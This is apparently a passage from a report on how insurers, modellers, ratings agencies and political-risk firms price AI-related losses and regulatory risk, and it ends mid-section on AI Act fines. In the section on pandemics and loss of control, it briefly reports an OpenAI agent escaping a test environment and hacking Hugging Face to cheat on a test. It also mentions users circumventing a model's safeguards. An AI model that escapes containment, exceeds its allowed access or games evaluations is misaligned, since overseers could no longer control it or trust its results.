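The scenarios specifically about AI are mostly descriptive. For *Understanding AI Exposures* (2026), the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's, asked insurers about four kinds of AI error, leading to professional indemnity, accident and health, cyber and product recall claims. Respondents rated the first three "plausible", the middle of a five-point scale, and product recall "highly unlikely". An insurer can't set a price with these ratings, because "plausible" could mean once in ten years or once in a thousand.

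The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM also named four scenarios: deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, defective output and an outage at a critical AI provider. But Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that they did not say which policies would pay for each.

CyberCube's framework is the broadest. It sorts AI losses into six families: legal problems with an AI system's data or design, bad information, bad decisions, physical harm, attacks that use or exploit AI, and failures in the AI supply chain. Laux and colleagues put these families and 11 types of policy in a blank grid, where each insurer can mark each combination as covered, silent or excluded. Their framework gives no probabilities or loss estimates.

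Scenarios with figures mostly concern conventional cyberattacks or pandemics. Lloyd's has produced one of each with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, a university research group. CIR Magazine's *Lloyd’s tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack* covers the cyberattack scenario, and Lloyd's own *Lloyd’s human pandemic scenario reveals potential global economic loss of $13.6trn* (2024) covers the pandemic. Munich Re worked on malware scenarios with the insurer Beazley and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re.

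| Source | Event | Estimated loss | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Data-destroying attack on the US, once in 200 years | More than $14 billion | Insurers |
| Munich Re and partners | Extreme malware attacks | More than twice the cyber market's premiums | Insurers |
| CIR Magazine, on Lloyd's and Cambridge | Simultaneous attacks on several financial firms | Up to $3.5 trillion | World economy |
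| Lloyd's and Cambridge | Human pandemic | $13.6 trillion over five years (range: $7.3–41.7 trillion) | World economy |

Insurers would pay only a fraction of the two largest losses. Even $3.5 trillion is nearly three times the capital of the US property and casualty industry. Munich Re concluded that the market could absorb the losses in its malware scenarios, because insurers can pay from capital as well as premiums and the losses would use up only a small share of the limits they have sold. Even if the market as a whole could absorb them, a small insurer that sells only cyber policies could fail.

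The cyber estimates depend heavily on how far malware could spread. *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model* (Araullo, 2025) describes a 2025 survey by CyberCube and Munich Re in which experts thought a major attack could affect 25% of the world's computer systems but fully compromise only about 15%. They saw no plausible scenario that affected more than half. The insurer with 1,000 policies of $1 million each would lose $150 million at 15% and $500 million at 50%.

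The closest evidence on the cost of an AI provider's outage comes from cloud outages. After an outage at Amazon Web Services, CyberCube estimated that insurers would lose between $38 million and $581 million, a wide range for an event that had already happened. Even the higher figure would have only a moderate effect on the industry. Another outage at a major provider, in November 2025, cost businesses an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Fraud overtakes ransomware in cyber risk rankings for insurers*. Insurers often pay little for short outages because many policies have waiting periods, like the 12 hours in the example. Insured losses from an AI outage would probably be similar for now, unless it lasted for days or the backups failed too.

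### Pandemics and loss of control

CyberCube's framework lists an AI-enabled biological threat, "Biological Agent/Design", among the physical harms, in the same category as faulty sensors and spoiled goods. It also includes an incident close to a loss of control, in which an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Laux and colleagues class this as a bad automated decision, alongside Air Canada's refund promise. That classification may help an insurer work out which policy would pay, but it doesn't help estimate how much worse the next escape could be.

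An insurer could apply Lloyd's estimates of the cost of pandemics in general to an outbreak that AI helped to cause, but it would still have to estimate how much AI adds to the probability. If AI added a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a pandemic of average severity, the expected cost would rise by $13.6 billion a year. No modeller appears to have published an estimate of that added probability, or of the probability that an AI system escapes human control.

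Some of this loss would reach insurers anyway. Life insurance generally pays for a death from disease regardless of how the outbreak began, so life insurers are already exposed to AI-enabled pandemics. If they use past pandemics to estimate that risk, their prices leave out any risk that AI adds. And because they charge policyholders rather than AI developers, even a correct price would give developers no reason to be careful.

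Many in the industry regard extreme AI risks as distant. CyberCube reports that the experts in its survey with Munich Re saw artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) as a greater concern in five or more years. Moody's executives writing for Carrier Management (2025) treated AI as "normal technology" and predicted that its future "may not be apocalyptic, but it will be litigated". An insurer that sells one-year policies can reasonably ignore a risk five years away, as long as it recognises it in time to raise its prices.

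### How insurers treat what they cannot model

The model assigns zero probability to any event missing from its event set. Removing the poisoned update from the example would cut the expected loss from $6 million to $4 million and the one-in-200-year loss from $400 million to $100 million. The insurer would appear to need much less capital, though its actual risk would not change.

Insurers that recognise this problem can exclude such losses, for instance those that begin with a model provider. Or they can set low policy limits, which at least leave customers with some cover. Trout and colleagues call these tools blunt but effective. Phillips (2026) reports in *Viewpoint* that more than 60 US insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions.

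The other response is to do nothing. In September, RAND researchers concluded that most insurers had taken no position on AI (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). They inferred this partly from the absence of AI exclusions in insurers' filings, so some of these insurers may have studied the risk privately. Those that haven't may have to pay claims for losses that their models leave out and their capital does not cover.

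According to Hinton (2026) in *Swiss Re*, Swiss Re and the London School of Economics argue that the most extreme accumulation of cyber losses is, by definition, too large for private insurers. This supports the case for state backstops, but the definition doesn't specify how large a loss private insurers can bear. They still need loss estimates to know which AI disasters would exceed that limit.

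### What could distort the models

Insurers get their models from only a few firms. *Actuarial Review* names CyberCube and Cyence as the leading cyber catastrophe models, and Moody's sells another. If all three put the annual probability of the poisoned update at 0.5% when it was really 1.5%, insurers using them would expect to lose $6 million a year instead of $10 million. An insurer that compared its prices with competitors' would not find the error. After a large loss, insurers might all raise prices or withdraw cover at once.

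Models from different firms may not be independent. CyberCube said that its joint survey with Munich Re added credibility to its own forecasts and improved Munich Re's internal model. The two firms can learn a lot from the same experts, but if those experts are wrong, both models may be wrong in the same way.

Modellers also have to rely on past cyber events, few of which were severe. CyberCube describes the lack of real extreme events as a fundamental challenge. Moody's has said that even the past decade's losses do not seem entirely relevant to today's risks. AI could make them even less relevant, as Laux and colleagues say that the time attackers need to exploit a new flaw is collapsing from months to hours. The Casualty Actuarial Society has suggested that actuaries revisit the frequencies in their catastrophe models after the release of Mythos. Ransomware shows how quickly cyber risk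 can change. It cost insurers $500 million in 2019 and between $4 billion and $6 billion in 2025.

The choice of scenarios is another source of error. A modeller can estimate the cost of an outage by multiplying its length by the revenue customers lose each day. Bad advice from a widely used AI model is much harder to price, because it might cause thousands of small losses over several months, many of which nobody traces to the model. Outages are therefore likely to get more attention than their share of the risk justifies. Trout and colleagues want modellers to publish AI scenarios with probable maximum losses and one-in-100-year or one-in-250-year loss estimates. These figures would help, but they could make the problem worse if they covered only the events easiest to quantify.

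### How the modellers reply

Modellers left out AI failures because they thought too few companies used AI for work that affected much of their revenue. In 2025 CyberCube and Cyence both told the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter that, for this reason, AI was not yet a "single point of failure", a shared technology whose failure could disrupt many companies. But in the first half of 2026 CyberCube urged modellers to begin including AI, saying this would become increasingly necessary if AI became core infrastructure. By September its framework listed AI as a single point of failure.

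Modellers and reinsurers also argue that AI mostly amplifies risks they already understand. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* takes this view of cyber insurance. If it is right, insurers can keep their existing models and assume more frequent attacks. That may be enough for cyberattacks, but it does not account for harm that involves no attacker. Laux and colleagues stress that AI can cause losses through flawed output even when it is working as designed.

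Another argument is that cyber losses have a natural limit because companies can often reverse the damage. They can restore a deleted database from a backup, for example, but they cannot reverse a death or, in many cases, a leak of private data.

Lloyd's says the scenarios it developed with Cambridge are meant to support creative thinking rather than predict individual outcomes, and that they do not replace the disaster scenarios its insurers must run. The $13.6 trillion is therefore not a forecast, and an insurer setting a premium still needs a probability.

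Moody's has some evidence that modellers can identify a new liability risk early. It says CoMeta began tracking lawsuits over harm from social media software in 2018, years before the recent jury verdicts against the industry. Insurers had time to change their prices and policy wordings because the science and the lawsuits developed slowly. They might get similar warning of claims that chatbots harm users' mental health, but a poisoned model update could cause most of its losses within days.

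## What ratings agencies and insurance supervisors say

If catastrophe models leave out AI failures, insurers that rely on them may hold too little capital. Ratings agencies could push insurers to hold more by threatening a downgrade. Supervisors, the public authorities that license insurers and check their finances, could order them to hold more. Both have written a lot about AI since 2025, but mostly about insurers' own use of it and the debt that finances data centres.

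### Two kinds of rating

A financial strength rating is an agency's opinion of whether an insurer can pay its claims. Many brokers and large companies avoid insurers that AM Best rates below A−, so an insurer downgraded below that rating can lose much of its business even if it has never missed a payment. Reinsurance contracts often let one party cancel or demand collateral if the other is downgraded.

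AM Best's main measure of capital, known as BCAR, compares what an insurer has with what it would need in a very bad year, such as the worst in 250:

BCAR = (available capital − required capital) ÷ available capital × 100

At that level, AM Best calls a score above 25 "strongest" and one between 10 and 25 "very strong". Suppose AM Best counted AI disasters the way it counts hurricanes, and take the insurer that would lose $400 million from a poisoned AI update. It has $1 billion of capital and needs $450 million for its other risks. If its model leaves out the update, its worst AI event costs $100 million and it scores 45. If the model includes the update, it scores 15. (This simply adds the risks together, while AM Best gives credit for diversification.)

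To get its score back to 25, the insurer could raise about $133 million, buy reinsurance or lower its policy limits. It could also exclude AI losses, which would restore the score without reducing the danger from AI.

A credit rating is an opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The most important dividing line on the scale is between BBB−, the lowest investment grade, and BB+, the highest "junk" grade. US rules require a life insurer to hold capital equal to roughly 2.2% of the value of a BBB− bond and 3.2% of the value of a BB+ bond, and many insurers and pension funds can buy few or no junk bonds. Borrowers rated BB+ or lower therefore have fewer possible lenders and usually pay more interest.

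### What the agencies say about insurers

None of the agencies appears to have announced a capital charge for AI liability. Morningstar DBRS, a smaller agency, has gone furthest in tying AI to ratings. *AI laggards face higher costs, slower claims* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that the agency now treats AI governance as the central credit issue for insurers. It expects weak oversight to raise insurers' costs and hurt their competitive position, according to *Morningstar DBRS Links AI Failures to Credit Ratings* (Mills, 2026). The agency had already warned in 2025 that badly managed AI could harm ratings (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2025, *AI offers huge potential to insurers, but also brings new risks*). These warnings mainly concern how insurers run their own AI. An insurer could manage its own AI well and still cover thousands of customers' chatbots without charging for the risk.

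S&P's commentary has a similar focus, as the title of Recamara's *AI governance will separate winning insurers from laggards* (2026) suggests. AM Best surveyed more than 150 insurers and managing general agents about adopting AI. Nearly 60% expected it to transform their business within three years, and respondents named data, security and old computer systems as the main obstacles. The answers may help AM Best judge which insurers will become more efficient, but not what insurers might owe when a customer's AI fails.

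At a briefing covered by Insurance Business, Moody's said AI's effect on insurers would be gradual and "credit neutral to positive", mostly because AI could make underwriting and claims handling more efficient. It left its outlooks for European insurers stable. Matthew Harrison, who spoke about AI liability, works for the part of Moody's that sells products to insurers, not the part that rates them. A later report from the ratings arm warned of new operational, regulatory and cybersecurity risks as insurers adopt AI, according to *AI expected to deliver gradual benefits and new risks* (Mixides, 2026).

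Fitch has come closer to addressing silent coverage. In April 2026 it said that cyber policies' wording on silent cyber and on losses that begin at another company "will be critical", according to Claims Journal (2026). This too was commentary, and TechNode Global reports that Fitch does not consider AI a near-term rating driver for financial institutions.

The firmest warning about accumulation concerns data centres. A credit analyst at S&P Global expects insurers to lack the capacity to cover the largest ones fully, because a single site can be worth $20–30 billion. Moody's warns that these sites cluster together and that a cyberattack on a cooling system could damage the chips inside. These risks are easier to track than customers' dependence on a shared AI model, because insurers know where the data centres are.

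Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) finds that a weakening market for liability insurance is making insurers reluctant to exclude AI. An insurer that keeps silent AI cover to hold on to customers may not see losses from that decision for years. Pressure from ratings agencies would therefore be especially useful now, because a lower capital score would penalize the insurer sooner.

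### How agencies rate AI developers and data centres

Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) gave Anthropic a BB+ rating in June 2026. *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, a Chinese-language article by 许 based on a Financial Times report, describes how KBRA reached the rating. All the reported inputs were financial. Anthropic supplied its revenue, its adjusted operating income and a forecast for the next quarter, but not its free cash flow. KBRA's analysts had to estimate missing figures and used a "risk score" instead of a full financial model.

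The BB+ rating applied to about $4.4 billion of junior debt in a $35 billion deal to finance chips. That debt depended on Anthropic's ability to pay and yielded about 8.5%, while the senior debt, which the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed, paid 5.75%. Banks then began preparing another $60 billion of debt, $18 billion of it junior, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026). At the same gap of 2.75 percentage points, the new junior debt would cost about $495 million a year more than at the senior rate. That is about ten times the highest published limit on an AI insurance policy. Interest costs could therefore influence a frontier developer far more than insurance premiums do, if lenders charged safer developers less.

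So far, the debate over these ratings has been about money. Rao (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* that bankers pressed the agencies to give the two companies investment-grade ratings quickly. They wanted BBB−, the same as Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI. Again drawing on the Financial Times, 鲍 explains in *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级* that S&P had cut Oracle to BBB− because of its $168 billion of debt, negative free cash flow and $260 billion of off-balance-sheet data-centre leases. Oracle still earned more than $20 billion in operating profit.

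S&P estimates that OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted work. A safety failure that cut OpenAI's income could therefore hurt Oracle's rating, but S&P would be reacting to the lost payments rather than to the failure itself.

Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, but its investors still worry about its spending. In October, Blackstone warned its own investors that Anthropic might receive a junk rating, according to EconoTimes' *FT* (2026). After Anthropic went public, International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026) listed the main concerns as its infrastructure commitments and whether it could generate enough cash to meet them.

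Fitch has done something that catastrophe modellers mostly have not, which is to publish probabilities for AI shocks. Beinsure's *AI Could Trigger Rating Downgrades in High-Risk Sectors, Insurance Insulated* (2026) describes its stress test, which has three scenarios:

- AI disrupts established companies faster than they can adapt.
- AI earns less than investors expected, and funding for it dries up.
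- Loans to AI-exposed companies, and investments in them, lose value.

Fitch gives each scenario a 10–20% chance over five years, or roughly 2–4% a year. It scores 107 parts of the economy by how much pressure the scenarios would put on ratings. Only 14 scored 60 or 80, where a downgrade of one or more notches becomes a stronger possibility. Business process outsourcing scored 80 and insurance brokers scored 60. *AI poses moderate disruption risk to wealth managers and retail banks* (Randall, 2026) reports a score of 40 for retail banks, which still signals a possible one-notch downgrade.

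None of the three scenarios involves a model that harms people, a huge court judgment or a government order to withdraw a product. Fitch's focus on overinvestment is understandable, since it affects far more borrowers today. In March Fitch thought this risk was largely confined to the biggest cloud companies and a few others, according to Ada Derana's *AI-Related Risks Rising for Software, Media, and Services Corporates* (2026). By July Fitch was warning that a fall in AI markets could affect the whole economy, Carrier Management reported.

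A safety failure can still affect a company's credit rating if it costs the company enough money. In 2019 Moody's lowered its outlook on the credit bureau Equifax to negative because of the costs of a 2017 data breach, in which hackers stole the records of about 147 million people. An agency could respond in the same way to wrongful-death judgments against an AI developer, but only after the harm had happened.

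### Harm that creditors do not bear

Even a rating that accounted for every safety risk would give a developer little reason to prevent a catastrophe, because it measures only the risk to creditors. Suppose a developer has $60 billion of debt and a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that bankrupts it, after which lenders lose 60% of their money. Their expected loss is:

0.001 × 0.6 × $60 billion = $36 million a year

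Lenders could cover that by charging an extra 0.06 percentage points of interest. Bankruptcy caps lenders' losses much as a policy limit caps an insurer's, so the extra charge would be the same whether the disaster did $200 billion or $20 trillion of damage.

A rating based on cash flow can also penalise caution. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a developer of that size delayed a model for more testing and lost 5% of one quarter's revenue, the delay would cost it $840 million. Analysts would see the lost revenue within months, but might never see the benefit of the tests. Shareholders have a stronger reason to avoid the disaster, since it would wipe out their investment, but they would not bear most of the harm either.

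### Who pays for a rating

Companies usually pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and can choose which agency to hire. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) tested whether charging issuers affects ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while S&P continued to charge investors until 1974. Between those dates, Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Agencies may be strongly tempted to give frontier developers higher ratings to win their business, because there are few such developers and they plan to borrow so much.

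Agencies reply that their business depends on investors' trust. US rules also bar staff who sell ratings from helping to decide them. Investors can form their own views. SpaceX's bonds, for example, have traded at higher yields than their rating implied. But a life insurer whose capital requirement depends on a bond's rating has a reason to welcome a generous rating.

Some agencies belong to companies that also sell risk models. Moody's sells insurers a service that matches lawsuits to the companies they insure, and its *Insurance Unlocked* webinar featured both its ratings analysts and its AI teams, with the company's own AI products on the agenda. Worried insurers buy more models, so this conflict would tend to make an agency exaggerate AI risk, while fees from issuers would tend to make it understate that risk. Moody's mild view of AI's effect on insurers shows no sign of exaggeration.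 A more practical danger is that an insurer could set its prices with a Moody's model and then show Moody's analysts the results as evidence that it has enough capital. If the analysts accepted them, an error in the model would distort both the price and the rating.

### What supervisors require

Insurers cannot easily choose their supervisor, and supervisors are responsible for more than creditors' money. But most of the supervisors' AI rules cover the AI that insurers use, such as a model that prices car insurance, rather than the AI they insure, such as a bank's chatbot.

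There are good reasons to regulate insurers' own use of AI. Mills cites a 2025 European study of 12.4 million insurance observations in which AI models overcharged the poorest policyholders. In August 2025 the European insurance authority, EIOPA, issued an opinion on how insurers should govern AI, including data, record-keeping and human oversight. In the United States, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin in 2023 that tells insurers to have a written programme for managing the AI they use, and many states have since issued it. Neither document requires insurers to hold capital against their customers' AI losses. Australia's prudential regulator also addressed firms' own AI risk in April and May 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026).

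In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It called for AI-specific stress tests by the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England, whose Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises insurers. A KPMG survey (2026) of 150 UK banking executives suggests that such tests are overdue. While 93% believed their bank could keep operating through a large AI disruption, 26% had never tested a failure of their AI systems and another 47% had done so only once.

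The PRA could also test how much insurers would owe when their customers' AI fails, as it did for cyber policies in its 2022 insurance stress test. A test of whether a bank or insurer can keep operating would not measure those liabilities.

The Treasury Committee also wanted the government to bring major AI and cloud providers under its rules for critical suppliers to the financial system, which would let supervisors examine them directly. Many financial firms might welcome this. At a 2025 workshop described by OSFI, Canada's financial supervisor, 52% of participants chose legislation on AI providers as one of the best ways to strengthen resilience. A single bank has little power to demand changes from a frontier developer, because there are few suppliers and switching costs are high.

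The closest precedent for the AI risk that insurers cover is a 2019 Lloyd's bulletin that made insurers state whether their policies covered cyber losses. Trout and colleagues want Lloyd's and the PRA to set a similar deadline for AI losses and to commission AI catastrophe scenarios. A deadline would make policies clearer, but insurers could meet it by excluding AI, and many are prepared to do so. According to Mills, about 2,370 filings of ISO's generative AI exclusions were in force across 49 states by July 2026.

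Supervisors could also add up AI exposure across the whole market, which no single insurer can do from its own policies. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* suggests measures including how many institutions use the same model, how much money an agent can move and how long it would take to reverse an error. These measures were proposed for financial firms' own AI, but insurers could ask their customers for the same information.

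These totals would be useful even if every insurer could survive the worst case. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. A stress test of insurers' solvency alone would miss most of that loss.

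## How political-risk firms and insurers price regulatory risk

Regulatory risk is the chance of loss from new rules, enforcement, fines or government orders. An AI developer faces this risk even if its models harm nobody, because a government can stop it from selling them. In 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic's models from military systems and, in a separate dispute, forced two of the company's models offline for more than two weeks. Political-risk firms try to forecast such events, and insurers cover a small part of the resulting losses.

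### What a worried company can buy

Consultancies such as Eurasia Group, Control Risks and Verisk Maplecroft sell forecasts and scores. A developer can use them to decide where to launch a product, but it bears the loss itself if the forecast is wrong.

Political-risk insurance pays an investor when a government seizes its business, cancels its licence or stops it from taking money out of the country. It protects foreign companies that a government singles out, and mostly leaves out ordinary regulation. The founding convention of MIGA, the World Bank Group's political-risk insurer, excludes "non-discriminatory measures of general application" that governments normally take to regulate their economies. Suppose a country requires every developer to test its models for six months before release. A foreign developer would lose six months of sales and have no claim. If the country cancelled only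 that developer's licence, to protect a local rival, the developer might have one. (MIGA insures only investments in developing countries, but private insurers commonly make a similar distinction.)

Liability insurance can pay for lawyers, and sometimes a settlement, when a regulator investigates. Directors' and officers' policies usually protect executives under formal investigation, but they give the company much less cover. An exclusion as broad as W.R. Berkley's could remove even that cover if the investigation concerned AI.

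### How consultancies build their lists and scores

Each January Eurasia Group names the ten political risks it considers most likely to play out that year (*The Top Risks of 2025*, Eurasia Group, 2025). The firm's president and chairman write the report as a series of ranked essays. *Top Risks 2026* (Bremmer and Kupchan, 2026) ranks "AI eats its users" eighth, for example, but gives no estimate of how likely it is or what it would cost. The report does score some of the Trump administration's actions by how far each breaks with precedent and weakens checks on the president, but those scores also rest on the judgement of the firm's analysts.

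Control Risks chooses its top risks around September and October, partner Claudine Fry explains in the firm's *RiskMap revisited*. For 2027 it raised its risk rating for 27 countries and lowered it for 11, according to its *See where risk is changing in 2027*. Anyone can read the firm's essays, but readers have to register to see the maps, and Control Risks sells briefings on what they mean for a particular company.

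Verisk Maplecroft relies more on data. It belongs to Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafted the standard AI exclusions. Verisk Maplecroft tracks more than 200 risks across countries, and FactSet's *At a Glance* describes a common scale from 0 to 10. The firm combines thousands of data sources with AI and its analysts' judgement, but calls its methods proprietary (Verisk Maplecroft's *Global Risk Data*). Outsiders can therefore learn what an index is meant to measure, but not how the firm weights each source.

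A country that scores 6 on such a scale is not necessarily twice as risky as one that scores 3. IHS Markit, for example, scored 211 countries and territories on a scale it described as relative. Insurers need probabilities, and Verisk Maplecroft sells some. Its Predictive War Index estimates the chance of war in a country over the next 12 months. Verisk (2023) also announced a model that forecasts damaging civil unrest at thousands of locations, which it built for insurers that price this risk.

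Neither product covers AI rules, and Verisk Maplecroft named no AI index when it announced 43 new and improved indices alongside the war index. An AI index would be hard to build because modellers would have few past events to test it against. Riots happen often enough, in enough places, to test a forecast, but the US government had never used export controls to restrict access to a frontier model before June 2026.

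Brokers and insurers also publish risk rankings, many of them based on surveys. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks risks by how severe its respondents think they are, and the broker Marsh and the insurer Zurich were partners on earlier editions. In the insurer Allianz's 2026 survey, AI pushed business interruption down to third place, according to Engineering News' *Cyber risks remain top business risk*. Surveys show what executives worry about, but a widely reported dispute can raise a risk's ranking without making the risk more likely.

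Some brokers start from losses and exposure instead. *Static risk models failing as geopolitical threats grow more complex* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Lockton found more conflict-related property losses in the past five years than in the previous decade. Insurers have no similar record of sales that AI companies lost to government orders.

### From a forecast to a premium

Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year in one country, and a consultancy estimates a 20% chance that the government will suspend its product there for six months. The expected loss of revenue is:

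0.20 × 6/12 × $500 million = $50 million

The answer depends heavily on both the probability and the length of the suspension:

| Chance of suspension | Expected loss if it lasts 18 days | Expected loss if it lasts six months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| 20% | $4.9 million | $50 million |
| 40% | $9.9 million | $100 million |

Suppose the developer could halve the chance of a suspension by spending $40 million on compliance. If the chance is 20%, the work would save an expected $25 million in revenue, which doesn't justify the cost on its own. If the chance is 40%, it would save an expected $50 million, which does. A consultancy that calls the risk "elevated" could mean either figure, so its client couldn't tell whether to spend the money.

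An insurer would start from lost profit rather than lost revenue. If the developer saved $100 million on computing and other costs during the suspension, its loss would be $150 million and the expected loss $30 million. If expenses and profit took 30% of the premium, the insurer would have to charge about $43 million for a policy that paid at most $150 million. Few companies would buy one year's cover at 29% of the limit. Those most willing to pay would probably be companies already in a dispute with the government, and they would know more about the dispute than the insurer.

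The usual policies would pay little or nothing for this loss:

| Policy | Would it pay for the lost sales? |
|---|---|
| Political-risk insurance | Perhaps, if a foreign government singled out the developer and the loss outlasted a waiting period, which is often six months or more |
| Directors' and officers', or errors and omissions | No, though it might pay for lawyers or for claims by shareholders and customers |
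| Property insurance with business interruption cover | Usually not, because nothing was physically damaged |
| Cyber insurance | Usually not, because no attack or technical failure caused the suspension |

### What the US government did to developers in 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, began with a contract that let the military use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

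In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the department's exclusion of Anthropic as a supplier. The law requires an agency to find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also held that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supports AI regulation.

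That ruling may not last. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against the company. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case in October, and as of November 20 the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

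The export controls came faster. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) recounts that President Trump created a voluntary review of new frontier models on June 2. Anthropic gave the government an early look at Fable 5 and worked with it to reduce the risks. But on June 12, after reports that users could get around the model's safeguards, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the department lifted the controls on June 30, after the company added safeguards.

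For the developer earning $500 million a year, an 18-day suspension would cost about $25 million in revenue. A consultancy that had correctly predicted the suspension but assumed it would last six months would have overestimated that loss tenfold. The largest loss may come after the suspension, because customers who have lost a supplier once may look for another.

CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both companies for possible consumer protection violations. Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

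Of the three cases, insurance fits the FTC investigation best, since a directors' policy might pay for the executives' lawyers. It fits the other two badly. The Pentagon was a customer that stopped buying, and Anthropic is not a foreign investor in the United States. Some trade policies cover a cancelled export licence, even when the exporter's own government cancels it, but usually for a particular sales contract and after a waiting period much longer than 18 days.

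Deployers were exposed too. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the US government because those employees had lost access to Anthropic's models. Cyber policies that cover supplier outages usually pay only if an attack or technical failure caused the outage, and many exclude government-ordered shutdowns.

### How the forecasts held up

In a risk called "AI Unbound", Eurasia Group's 2025 report forecast that most governments would regulate AI lightly and that safeguards would not keep up with the technology. GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* called this the hardest of the ten forecasts to judge and suggested that it "may have been a bit early". The review cited China's success in getting the Trump administration to allow chip exports, and the Communist Party's ability to manage AI's effects on China's politics. Neither reason shows whether governments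 regulated AI lightly, the part of the forecast that mattered to a company planning for new rules.

The 2026 report predicted that companies under pressure to earn money would fill their chatbots with advertising and make them more addictive. It also said the Trump administration was "more likely to backstop the AI sector" than to make it pay for the harm. Two months later the administration declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Neither that decision nor the export controls concerned advertising or addictive chatbots, so the forecast was not exactly wrong. But a client who had read only the AI chapter would have been badly surprised.

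The useful warning was in the chapter on American politics, which Bremmer and Kupchan ranked first. They wrote that companies would have to consider their exposure to the US government in important decisions, and that those out of favour might face investigations or lose federal contracts. Anthropic soon faced both. The FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI, however, so its investigation of Anthropic may not have been political. Eurasia Group foresaw how the government might act against a company but did not connect this to AI developers.

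Control Risks named the race for computing power as its AI risk for 2026. Six months later its digital risk director, Caitlin Egen, said clients had more practical questions, such as how to use AI without losing control of it. Her colleague Jonathan Wood said clients worried most about unpredictable American foreign policy. Control Risks had covered that risk under a separate heading, "New Rules – No Rules World".

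In Europe, timing has been the hardest part to forecast. BISI's *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation* expected the AI Act's most consequential duties, those for high-risk systems, to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU has since moved to postpone most of them, to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay mainly helps deployers and the companies that sell to them. Frontier developers' duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine those developers since August 2026.

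None of these consultancies appears to publish a scored record of its forecasts. GZERO Media, which belongs to Eurasia Group, writes a verdict on each risk, and it called the predicted breakdown between the US and China the least accurate forecast of 2025. In Control Risks' gentler review, Fry said the firm's risks had "stood the test of time really well", though she added that it was early in the year.

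A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, and lower is better. The method requires numerical probabilities, which the annual lists mostly lack, and many forecasts. Suppose a firm gave ten unrelated events a 20% chance each. If every probability was right, two events would happen on average, but there would still be a 12% chance of four or more. A reader might therefore need years of annual lists to judge whether a forecaster was skilled or lucky.

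### The incentive to publish a striking list

The annual lists also advertise the firms that write them. Control Risks' *Risk, decision making and opportunity in a twilight world*, its chief executive's introduction to the 2027 list, predicts a "whiplash of regulation" starting in January, after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. It says companies will need outside intelligence and decision support, and ends by inviting readers to get in touch. Control Risks' *A rapidly evolving AI risk landscape* says the firm also sells assessments of AI suppliers.

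The prediction about regulation may well be right, but a consultancy has much more to lose by missing a crisis than by raising a false alarm. If the crisis never comes, clients may think their precautions worked. Eurasia Group also names ten risks every year, so the length of its list doesn't indicate how dangerous the year looks.

Some of what the firms publish goes against this incentive. Eurasia Group's 2026 report includes four "red herrings", dangers that it thinks others exaggerate. Control Risks named "playing it safe" as one of its top risks for 2027 and urged companies to look for opportunities. (It would presumably be happy to advise on those too.)

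### Can a company insure its fines?

The AI Act's maximum fines depend on the breach and on worldwide turnover. For all but small companies, the limit is the higher of a fixed amount and a percentage. The last two columns apply the limits to two invented companies:

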